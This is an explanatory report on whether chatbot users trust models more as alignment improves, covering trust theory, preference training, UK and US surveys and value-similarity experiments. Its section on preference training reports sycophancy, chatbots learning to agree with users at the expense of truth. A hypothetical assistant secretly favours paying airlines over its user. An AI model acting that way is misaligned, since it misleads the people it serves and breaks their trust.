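# Do people trust chatbots more when the models are better aligned with human intentions?

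## What trust and alignment mean when someone uses a chatbot

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The developer then trains the model further to do what people want, and success in this is called alignment. It seems natural to expect that people will trust a chatbot more as its alignment improves, and developers have a commercial interest in this being true. Whether it is true depends partly on how the terms are defined, and researchers have several definitions of trust and at least as many of alignment.

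### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Suppose a tenant who has just moved out asks a chatbot whether her landlord is allowed to keep part of her deposit because of nail holes in the walls. She also asks it to write a letter claiming the money back. She does not know the law and cannot quickly check the answer. If it is wrong, she may lose the money or start a dispute she cannot win.

Her trust is her willingness to depend on the chatbot when it could be wrong or act against her interests. Her reliance is what she does next, whether she sends the letter as it stands, rewrites it or rings a housing charity. The chatbot's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would make her trust deserved. One of them is reliability, meaning how often its answers are correct.

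People often rely on a chatbot without trusting it, or trust it without relying on it. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a letter about her deposit might send it despite serious doubts, because the deadline is midnight and a solicitor would cost more than the deposit. Or she might trust the chatbot completely and still ask her sister, who is a solicitor. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines, explain this difference using a model from social psychology. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only as circumstances allow. In their account, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, and workload, self-confidence and lack of time all affect whether trust leads to reliance. The number of people who use a chatbot therefore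 doesn't show by itself how many trust it.

The idea of trust as a willingness comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", and so to have something to lose, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. They distinguished trust from cooperation, since an employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts if he knows that a powerful manager would punish any cheating. They also distinguished it from predictability, since employees can predict that a boss will punish whoever brings bad news, and therefore avoid bringing him any. Willingness also differs from trust as Lee and See's attitude, because the tenant may think highly of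 the chatbot and still be unwilling to stake a large deposit on it.

More trust is an improvement only where the system deserves it. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. They give examples of both errors. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See add two finer measures. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes, so a user with poor resolution trusts a weak model nearly as much as a strong one. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right function or moment, as when the tenant trusts the chatbot's writing but doubts its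 legal information.

Users do not see trustworthiness directly. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) describes how they infer it from cues such as explanations, documentation, the look of the interface and the way a chatbot phrases things. People often process these cues by rules of thumb, and a developer can supply a cue without the quality it suggests. The paper uses a test for warranted trust from earlier work by Jacovi and colleagues, which checks whether changing a system's trustworthiness changes people's trust in it. A rise in trust after an update would pass only if the improvement in trustworthiness caused it, rather than a new logo or a friendlier tone.

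### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues reviewed the many lists of what makes one person trust another and reduced them to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is how much the other party seems to want to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit to themselves. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting them finds acceptable, so a party that consistently puts profit above everything else lacks integrity unless that person accepts this principle.

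Mayer and colleagues give the example of a young employee choosing a mentor. An able and honest manager with no particular attachment to her might use what she confides about her mistakes to help the company at her expense. A kind manager who does not know how the company works could wreck her career while trying to help. A serious lack of ability, benevolence or integrity can undermine trust, though people also differ in their general propensity to trust, which affects everything else. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, before there is much evidence of benevolence, and benevolence to matter more over time. They offered these as propositions for others to test.

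The scheme is still in use. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an AI assistant that helps people understand Reddit posts, asked users to judge statements including that the assistant had their best interests in mind, was honest, and had the expertise to analyse the post.

For machines, Lee and See use a parallel set that Lee developed earlier with Neville Moray: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how dependably, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it.

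| Trust in a person | Trust in automation | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | Does the chatbot get questions about deposits right? |
| Integrity | Process | Does it reach its answer in a sound way, and would it tell the landlord the same thing? |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Did its makers build it to serve people in her position? |

The last row moves from a mentor's own goodwill to a machine's purpose, which belongs to the people who designed it. Lee and See observe that users will often credit a machine with a good purpose only if someone has told them what the designers intended. Users also infer a sound process from good performance, and a good purpose from a sound process. The tenant sees only one well-written letter and infers the chatbot's process and purpose from it.

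### Competence and alignment, in the assistant and in its developer

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) explicitly includes developers in its account of trust. The researchers, who all worked at Google, a developer of such assistants, ask when a user's trust would be justified, meaning that her evidence gives her good reason to think the assistant trustworthy. They give four conditions. The assistant must be able to do what it is supposed to do, and it must be aligned with users' values and interests. The developer must be competent to build an assistant with those capabilities, and must have the competence, motives and commitments to build one that is aligned. Competence here corresponds to ability in the 1995 scheme, and alignment covers both benevolence and integrity.

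Two of their examples show why they separate the assistant from its developer. In the first, a company trains a medical assistant on a web forum where laypeople discuss their symptoms, and the assistant might then give persuasive but unsafe advice that the company never wanted. In the second, a user thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her. This assistant would still pass a test of whether it can book a flight correctly.

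Since users know far less than developers about what a system optimises for, Manzini and colleagues want evidence from the assistant's design, the developer's internal practices, and outside bodies such as auditors and regulators. They also note that evidence reduces the need for trust. A patient can feel confident in a hospital without knowing her surgeon's motives, because surgeons must be licensed and are bound by law.

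Some philosophers think it is a category error to speak of trusting a chatbot, because people can only rely on machines, not trust them. Trusting someone means counting on her goodwill or her commitments, so her failure counts as betrayal, whereas an alarm clock that fails to ring has merely broken. On this view, a chatbot has no goodwill and makes no commitments, so the tenant can only predict what it will do.

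Manzini and colleagues concede that AI systems lack the motives of a moral agent and cannot truly betray anyone. But they argue that trust in a system may derive from trust in the people who made and tested it, and those people can betray. Users also often experience the relationship as one of trust even when they know they are talking to a machine, which leaves them open to harm. Finally, they argue that mere reliance assumes law-like regularity, which complex and partly autonomous AI systems do not offer. This last argument is weaker than they suggest, because the owner of an old car can be uncertain whether it will start and still only rely on it, not trust it. The argument about developers is stronger, and it implies that some apparent trust in a chatbot may be trust in a company.

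Research on what users do and feel doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a person can be willing to depend on a chatbot whether or not it deserves trust. Manzini and colleagues discuss when trust would be deserved, and they call their investigation philosophical rather than empirical. They leave open whether real users pay attention to alignment at all.

### Alignment with what, and in whose judgement

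Developers often mean something narrower by alignment than Manzini and colleagues do. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), an earlier paper by their co-author, the philosopher Iason Gabriel, describes a range of things an artificial agent might align with, including what a person's behaviour reveals she prefers and what she would want if she were rational and informed. Instructions and intentions are simpler candidates. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) uses the story of King Midas to show that a machine that doesn't grasp context may take instructions literally. For example, the tenant who types "make it as threatening as you can" does not want a letter that promises the landlord a prison sentence.

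Intent alignment is the extent to which a model does what its user meant it to do. For the tenant, that means producing a firm letter that the landlord will take seriously. Value alignment is the extent to which a model's conduct fits what its user, or people in general, consider important. The two can conflict in a single request. If the tenant wants to claim, falsely, that the holes were there when she moved in, a chatbot that makes the lie convincing follows her intention but violates most people's values, perhaps including her own when she is calmer.

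An assistant can conflict with its user's values without any bad intention. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical teacher whose assistant answers her mail while she is away. A student asks for more time after a family emergency, and the assistant politely refuses, citing the teacher's rules and past decisions. The teacher would have said yes, but the assistant missed the values behind those decisions.

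Hegemann and colleagues distinguish a model's actual alignment from perceived alignment, which is a user's own judgement that the model shares or serves her aims and values. This distinction matters for much of the evidence about trust, because users can judge a system only by its behaviour, not by its internal objectives, so questionnaires can measure only perceived alignment. A user may feel that a chatbot is on her side when it drafts a letter calling her landlord a bully, even if the letter loses her the case. She may also find it cold when it tells her that the landlord is probably within his rights, though that answer could save her the court fee. A survey finding that people who feel aligned with a chatbot also trust it would therefore not be enough to show whether better-aligned models earn more trust.

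What people value also differs from what they prefer when someone offers them a choice, though much of the technical literature overlooks this difference. Hegemann and colleagues cite a review of 94 papers on value alignment, 82% of which treated preferences as a stand-in for values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences may be misinformed or harmful, or may have adapted to poor circumstances. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence about values but a poor final target. The most common way of shaping chatbots still starts from preferences.

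### How preference training works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the method to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of requests, and the model learned to imitate those answers. Preference training came next and had three parts.

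1. **People compare answers.** For each request the model produced between four and nine answers, and a contractor ranked them.
2. **A reward model learns the comparisons.** This is a second model, which gives any answer a score. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the rankings.
3. **The chatbot learns to score well.** It answers fresh requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from where it started.

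The reward model usually predicts which of two answers a person will prefer from the difference in their scores. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The chatbot's training then maximises the average score minus the penalty for drift. Neither formula includes what the user meant or whether the answer is true, so these affect training only as far as they influenced the people who ranked the answers.

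The people who rated the answers were contractors, not the users. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor who reads only the text of a request may misjudge what its author wanted. They also acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with broader human values. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Training a model to win their approval serves the user's intention reasonably well when a good answer is easy to recognise, but it may not for the tenant's question. A rater who knows no more housing law than the tenant has to choose between an answer in her favour and a warning that she may lose.

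If raters prefer agreeable answers, the chatbot may learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising the user at the expense of truth or good advice. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 human comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

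A small lean towards agreement can grow in training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved when it does (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the procedure above). When a user holds a false belief, light training changes how often the model endorses it by approximately β × Cov(agreement, reward), where β is the strength of the training and the covariance is positive if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. To see how often agreeing answers score higher, they took factual questions, added pressure from a mistaken user, produced 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Selecting harder for high scores made agreement more common on those questions and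 rarer on the others, so preference training often pushes a model towards the truth too.

How strongly raters favour agreeable answers depends on who they are and what they are asked to do. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction or resistance, so telling a tenant who is right about the law that she is right does not count. They used a language model to grade the answers in three collections of human preferences. In every collection, the preferred answer and its rival were usually tied on agreeableness. When they differed, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by a margin of 10.6 percentage points of all comparisons in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection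 from five countries. Much of this preference for agreeable answers appeared where agreement was appropriate. But where users made mistaken claims about morals or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Raters usually prefer answers that serve users well, though on some questions some raters do not, so it is too simple to say that human feedback teaches flattery. Since 2022, developers have also added other training methods, including feedback from AI systems and rewards for answers that a program can check. Still, a model can become better at winning approval without becoming better at doing what its users intend, and a user who sees only the answers may be unable to tell which has happened.

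### Four views of what trust follows

Accounts of why people trust chatbots differ over which of these things users respond to. On one view, people trust a chatbot to the extent that they think it understands and serves their aims. On another, they rely on what has worked for them before and pull back when they catch it in an error. A third possibility is that people trust a chatbot that agrees with them, in which case a developer who trains a model to contradict users when they are wrong may lose their trust even though the model has become more trustworthy. On the last view, trust depends on the company behind the product, so much of the tenant's willingness to send the letter would have been settled before she typed her question.

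## How trust is measured in surveys, online posts and records of use

Researchers can test these views by measuring trust in four ways. They can ask thousands of people a single question, give a smaller group a questionnaire with many items, classify what people post publicly about chatbots, or record what people do. These methods often produce different results for the same chatbot, because someone who says she distrusts it may still ask it for advice every morning.

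### Single questions

The simplest question is whether someone trusts a chatbot. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) warn that this question may be too vague and suggest asking whether people trust the chatbot to do a specific task. If the tenant says she trusts her chatbot, she may mean that it writes well, knows the law or will keep her address private. If she says she trusts it to get the deadline for a claim right, her answer is much easier to interpret, and one question may be enough.

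Pollsters can afford to ask a nationally representative sample a single question and repeat it in the same words every year. Such polls are the best evidence of how common an opinion is, but they give little information about the reasons for it. Because each person gives only one answer, a careless click or an unusual reading of "somewhat" can distort it. If the question names no topic, someone who trusts a chatbot with recipes but not with medicines has to average the two.

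### Two trust questionnaires

A questionnaire with many items reduces the effect of misreading any one of them. People rate how much they agree with each statement, and researchers combine statements that people tend to answer alike into subscales.

Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire, published in 2019, has 19 statements in six subscales. The HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires about robots and other machines, lists all the statements in *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025). According to *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024), three of the subscales correspond to Lee and See's performance, process and purpose, while familiarity and a person's general propensity to trust affect how much those three matter.

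| Subscale | Example of a statement | Lee and See's term |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and competence | "The system works reliably." | Performance |
| Understandability and predictability | "The system reacts unpredictably." | Process |
| Intention of developers | "The developers take my well-being seriously." | Purpose |
| Propensity to trust | "Automated systems generally work well." | None |
| Familiarity | "I have already used similar systems." | None |
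| Trust in automation | "I trust the system." | None |

Two of the statements are about the developers, so an average of all 19 would mix trust in a chatbot with trust in the company behind it. If that average rose after an update, researchers could not tell from it whether users had noticed better answers or read a flattering article about the company. To separate the two, they need to report the subscales.

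Körber defined trust much as Mayer and colleagues had, as a willingness to be vulnerable. But the expert reviewers at the HRI Scale Database judged that the questionnaire's final statements do not capture this definition. Most of the statements are about what people think of a system, not what they would risk by relying on it. The reviewers also credited the questionnaire with only eight of the 13 points on their checklist for building a scale. In a driving simulator, people's scores did predict how much they relied on an automated car, but this may not hold for chatbots. Researchers often replace "the system" with "the chatbot" without checking that the new version still measures the same thing.

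Malle and Ullman designed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust to cover people, robots and AI systems. People rate how well single words and short phrases, such as "skilled" or "has integrity", describe an agent. To choose the terms, the researchers asked people to place 62 candidates on a line between trusting an agent to complete a task and trusting it not to put them at risk. They expected the terms to form two groups but found four. In a later study, 92 people each sorted 41 terms into two to six groups and then named the groups. The most common names described groups close to the earlier four, plus a fifth for kindness and care.

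The current version therefore has five subscales with four items each. The reliable and competent subscales make up performance trust, and the ethical, transparent and benevolent subscales make up moral trust. This split helps show whether alignment increases trust, because Manzini and colleagues' notion of alignment covers both benevolence and integrity. If people trusted a new model more because it seemed better aligned, moral trust should rise. A rise in performance trust alone would suggest that they just found the model more capable.

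Trust in a robot's competence and trust in its benevolence can move in opposite directions. In *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), people rated a robot before and after contact with it. The robot's scores for reliability and competence fell, while those for benevolence rose. An average of all the items could have hidden both changes.

More often the two halves rise and fall together. Malle and Ullman report that correlations between the subscales are often above 0.5, and that statistical analyses of people's ratings typically find two factors rather than five. People may distinguish kindness from honesty when they sort words, yet give a chatbot they like high marks for everything. Ullman found, however, that telling people about an agent's kindness changed its benevolence score more than its other scores, so the subscales can pick up specific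 information. The authors call for more tests of this sort. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) argues that sorting words in online studies may not produce a measure that works when people deal with a robot, a doubt that also applies to chatbots.

People can choose "Does Not Fit" instead of a number for any item, which deals with the philosophers' objection that machines have no goodwill. They choose it more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items. Without this option, someone who thinks it absurd to call a chatbot sincere would still have to rate its sincerity, and a middle score would look like moderate trust.

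### Public posts

Researchers also measure trust using unprompted online posts about chatbots. They collect posts that mention a chatbot and have people label a sample as expressing trust, distrust or neither. A language model then labels the rest, and the researchers check some of its labels against the human ones. Researchers have done this with Reddit posts. Posts are dated, so they can show a change in expressed trust in the week after a company releases a new model, which a yearly survey would miss. Posters also often explain what pleased or annoyed them.

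People who post about chatbots are not a representative sample of users. Someone may write three angry posts about a court case that a chatbot invented, while a tenant who used one to write a letter that worked reasonably well tells nobody. Sarcasm is hard to classify, and so are remarks that combine distrust with reliance, such as "I don't trust it but I use it for everything".

Even a fairly accurate classifier can badly miscount the posts that express trust. Suppose that 100 posts in a thousand express trust, and that the classifier labels 90 of them correctly but also mislabels one in ten of the other 900. It will label 180 posts as trusting, and half of those labels will be wrong. If its error rate stays the same from month to month, a rise or fall in the total may still be real, so classified posts are better evidence of changes in trust than of how many people trust chatbots.

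### Ratings, repeat use and following advice

Companies hold records of what millions of people do with chatbots. These records are direct evidence of reliance, but trust can only be inferred from them. Ratings are the easiest records to collect, and Anthropic has studied the thumbs-up clicks that users give its chatbot Claude. A rating mostly reflects what someone thought of an answer at the time. A tenant who uses a chatbot to write a letter may click the thumbs-up when she reads it, weeks before she learns whether it got the law right.

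Repeat use is a stronger sign that people find a chatbot worth having, but they may return out of habit, because it is free or because their employer pays for it. Some experiments ask people whether they would return. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), a study of how people judge human experts who use AI, treats intended reuse as an outcome separate from trust. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which concerns flattering chatbots, reports performance trust, moral trust and likelihood of return separately.

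The most direct measure of reliance is whether people follow advice, particularly when researchers know which advice is wrong. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock, to make with an AI assistant. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the other half straight away. The researchers had prepared all the answers in advance with language models. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement in the instructions, for example by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to install when the deadline was one week.

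People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct answers, 76% against 61%. They reviewed each answer for an average of 55 seconds, against 81, and felt that the assistant better understood what mattered to them. Yet their ratings on three items from the Short Trust in Automation Scale, a different questionnaire from Körber's, did not differ significantly from the other group's. If Zheng and colleagues had used only the trust items, they would have missed the difference in what people did.

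Participants' self-reports were not much help either. Of the 180 participants, 143 said that they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI, which is hard to reconcile with how many faulty answers they accepted. Of those who had answered the assistant's questions, 81% agreed that the questions made them trust the final answer more. They may have trusted that particular answer more without changing their opinion of the assistant, or they may have been guessing at the causes of their own attitudes, as people often do.

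Behaviour is also an ambiguous measure of trust. Participants accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the fault. Some may not have cared about the requirement, since the decisions were imaginary and a bad choice had no consequences for them. Hegemann and colleagues observe that records of what people accept cannot by themselves show why they accept it.

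### Trust in chatbot information in the UK

Most figures about public trust in chatbots come from single questions. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults online in December 2025. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies, and designed the sample to represent the UK population by age, gender and region. The survey used the words "AI chatbots" and gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and others as examples, so the answers are about chatbots in general as people knew them in late 2025, not any one model.

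Each person rated how much they trusted information from chatbots and five other sources on two topics, chosen at random from six. The possible answers were "not at all", "not very much", "somewhat" and "very much". People who had never used a chatbot also answered. The analysis of who trusts chatbots used about 640 people's answers on each topic.

| Topic | Trusted chatbots at least somewhat | Trusted them very much |
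|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health issues | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

Much of this trust is lukewarm. On legal matters, such as the tenant's deposit, about half the respondents chose "somewhat". That could mean they would act on an answer, or read it and then look elsewhere. The comparison with other sources is easier to interpret, because someone who chooses "somewhat" readily for chatbots probably does so for every source. People trusted chatbots less than experts and online search on every topic, and less than friends and family on every topic except climate change. They trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television, and much more than social media.

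Enock and Margetts also found that 77.3% of respondents agreed with the statement "I feel enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots", and 69.6% with "I feel worried about the potential risks of AI chatbots". These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 46% of respondents must have agreed with both.

Regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trust. People who used chatbots at least once a week had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting them, depending on the topic, after the researchers allowed for age, gender, education and politics. The difference is smaller when expressed as a ratio of percentages. If 45% of less frequent users and non-users trusted chatbots on some topic, odds 3.7 times as high would mean that 75% of regular users did.

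In the sample, 92.7% of respondents had tried a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey of the UK for the BBC. Most respondents had a degree, and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. Enock and Margetts warn that their rates of use are unlikely to represent the country. Regular users were also more trusting, so the trust figures are probably too high for the country as well.

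### Use, expectations and confidence in the US

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, most of them online and some by telephone. Pew gives a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points for the whole sample. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) lists the questions in full. Asked "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?", 49% said yes and 51% said no.

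Pew also asked everyone what they thought "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on society over the next 20 years" would be. 40% said very or somewhat negative, 16% said very or somewhat positive, 31% expected equal amounts of both, and 13% were not sure. Fewer people (31%) expected a negative effect on themselves, and more (23%) expected a positive one.

Americans' confidence in AI companies stayed low while chatbot use grew. When Pew asked how much confidence people had "in U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", 8% said a great deal or quite a bit, 25% said some, 38% said not too much, 21% said none and 6% were not sure. The share with little confidence or none was 59%, the same as when Pew asked the question in August 2024. Over the same period, the share of adults using chatbots rose from 33% to 49%. Pew changed the wording of the question about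 chatbot use, but the real rise was probably no smaller, because the 2024 version asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which is easier to say yes to.

*Americans and AI 2026*, Pew's report on the survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in the companies. Two years earlier, there had been no meaningful difference between the parties. Both groups had access to the same chatbots, so something other than product quality probably caused the gap.

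The 2,502 people who did not use chatbots rated each of five possible reasons for not using them. Lack of interest was the most common major reason, at 60%, followed by concern about how their personal information would be used, at 54%. The statement "I don't trust them to give accurate information" was a major reason for 45% and a minor one for another 30%. Not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason for 29%, and fear that others would judge them for only 3%.

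### Why the two surveys are compatible

These surveys asked different questions, so they don't show that the British trust AI and Americans fear it. Enock and Margetts asked about the accuracy of information from chatbots on particular topics, while Pew asked about the effects of all AI on society over 20 years and about the conduct of companies. The same person could give trusting answers to one survey and distrustful answers to the other without contradicting herself. For example, a nurse who uses ChatGPT to look up housing rules may find it accurate, but also expect AI to put her brother out of work and have no faith in the people who run OpenAI.

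Pew found that 58% of chatbot users said chatbots made them better informed, while 10% said chatbots made them less informed. Younger adults use chatbots more than older adults do, yet 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

The two samples also differ in their share of regular users. About two-thirds of the British sample used chatbots at least weekly, while about a third of the American sample used them several times a week or more. If 75% of regular users and 45% of everyone else in both countries trusted chatbots on some topic, a sample with two-thirds regular users would show 65% trusting them, and a sample with one-third would show 55%. That ten-point gap would come entirely from the different shares of regular users.

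### What a link between trust and use can show

The link between regular use and trust could have several explanations. People who already trust chatbots may use them more, or people may start out sceptical, get useful answers and come to trust them. Those who get bad answers may stop using chatbots, leaving mostly satisfied users. A job that requires a chatbot, or general confidence with technology, could also raise both use and trust. Enock and Margetts controlled for age, gender, education and politics, but not for job requirements or confidence with technology.

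Non-users' answers in Pew's survey offer some support for the idea that distrust reduces use, although people asked why they have never done something may choose whichever reason sounds sensible. The British data show that trust and use do not always go together. Among regular users, older people were less likely to use chatbots for each of the five purposes in the survey. But after the researchers controlled for regular use, older people were somewhat more likely to trust chatbots on elections, law and health.

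Comparing countries does not settle whether use is a sign of trust. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, in which 58% of employees used AI at work regularly or semi-regularly and 53% trusted it for work. India, China and Nigeria were high on both measures. In most North American and European countries, about half of employees used AI regularly but only 40% to 48% trusted it, so some were presumably relying on tools they did not trust. The survey included a question about whether people rely on AI's output to inform decisions, which is close to asking whether they use it, so some of the match between trust and use may come from the wording.

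To find out which causes which, researchers have to change one and measure the other, either by randomly assigning people to different versions of a chatbot or by following the same people as they start using one. This requires repeated measurement, which can be tedious, but Malle and Ullman found that a ten-item version of their questionnaire works well for it. Neither the British survey nor Pew's followed individuals in this way.

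### Why national surveys rarely ask about alignment

Pew's survey, the British trust questions and most of the large surveys that Stanford HAI brings together don't include a question about whether chatbots do what users mean or share users' values. In 2025, for example, Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, whether these products made them nervous and whether they trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. Its closest question to alignment was whether people trusted AI not to discriminate against any group. Global Dialogues, an international survey series, comes closer because it has separate questions about chatbots and the companies that make them.

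One likely reason is that pollsters have had no standard question to borrow. Zheng and colleagues knew of no established scale for measuring whether people felt that the assistant was aligned with their intentions, so they wrote three statements of their own. Hegemann and colleagues published their Perceived Value Alignment Scale, which measures perceived alignment with values, only in October 2026. Pollsters also like to repeat old questions to track trends, and many of those questions date from when most people took AI to mean face recognition or targeted advertising.

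The other difficulty is that half of American adults do not use chatbots. They can say whether AI makes them nervous, but they cannot judge from experience whether a chatbot did what they meant. Pew could put that question to the other half, naming the chatbot each person uses most. Their answers would still be about perceived alignment. The tenant with the well-written letter, for example, would probably say that her chatbot had understood her perfectly.

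## The view that trust follows shared aims and values

On the view that trust follows shared aims and values, people trust a chatbot mainly because they believe it serves their aims, including those they haven't stated. A tenant who asks a chatbot to help recover her deposit, for example, cannot list everything she cares about. She wants the money, but she may also need a reference from the landlord, and she would rather lose £50 than accuse him of something he didn't do. If she believes the chatbot serves these aims too, she has a reason to rely on it for the parts of the letter she never thought to specify.

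One argument for this view is that a track record covers only the kinds of question a chatbot has already answered, while an adviser who wants what the user wants should also do acceptably in cases nobody has tried. Hegemann and colleagues make this argument about AI systems that act on their users' behalf, because such systems will face situations that no study can cover in advance. Economists similarly argue that the less an employer can watch an employee, the more it matters that the two want the same thing.

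Research on trust in institutions also supports this view. *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021) cites research in which people based their trust in a public agency on whether they felt it shared their goals, values and opinions. For example, Colorado residents trusted the US Department of Agriculture more when they thought its values resembled theirs. Similarly, someone who cares more about a building's cost than its looks will tend to trust an architect who has shown the same priority.

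### Experiments with agents that share a person's values

Mehrotra and colleagues tested whether the same is true of machines. Their 89 participants filled in a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Each participant then received advice from five AI agents. One agent promoted the two values that the participant ranked highest, another the next two, and so on down to the lowest two. Participants imagined they were about to enter a building to rescue a hostage. Every agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, then added advice that reflected its values. For instance, an agent that promoted security and self-direction told participants to hand the kidnapper over to the police but let them choose their equipment.

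People trusted an agent more when they thought its values were close to their own. The rank correlation was 0.46, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. It was 0.47 for questions about benevolence and 0.37 for questions about willingness, which come closest to measuring trust as a willingness to depend on the agent. When participants chose an agent to take into the building, more than 72% took the one they had ranked highest on value similarity and trust.

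The experiment did not go as planned, however. Participants felt more similar to agents that promoted their second pair of values than to agents that promoted their top pair. The researchers therefore dropped their own categories and analysed only how similar participants felt to the agents. The result is a correlation between two opinions that the same people gave one after the other. The experiment also suggests that a designer can build an agent around someone's most important values without that person noticing the match.

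Li and Xu (2025), in *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction*, avoided this problem by telling people how similar the agents were. In one experiment, 58 people aged 18 to 28 saw charts comparing their values with those of a similar AI system and a dissimilar one. They then imagined making decisions in finance, healthcare and human resources, and said whose advice they would adopt. They strongly preferred the similar AI, by an average of 1.63 standard deviations. But they had little other information about the systems, and could more or less infer from the charts which answer the researchers expected. In an earlier experiment, 73 people judged the similarity for themselves from what the AI systems said about social issues, and the preference was about half as large, at 0.85 standard deviations.

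Neither experiment measured how people used advice. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave people dilemmas about allocating kidneys, with recommendations from an AI whose ethical values were similar to theirs, recommendations from an AI whose values were dissimilar, or no recommendations. When the AI disagreed with them, people changed their decisions more often if its values were similar to theirs. But the dissimilar AI had the larger effect on decisions overall.

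The likely reason is that the dissimilar AI disagreed more often. Suppose the similar AI disagrees with someone in 20 cases out of 100 and changes her mind in six of them, while the dissimilar AI disagrees in 60 and changes her mind in 12. She defers to the similar AI in 30% of disagreements and to the dissimilar AI in only 20%, but the dissimilar AI changes twice as many of her decisions. Narayanan and colleagues also found that people responded to the values apparent in the recommendations, not to a perception that the AI was similar to them. This supports a link between shared values and reliance, but casts some doubt on the idea that perceived alignment explains it.

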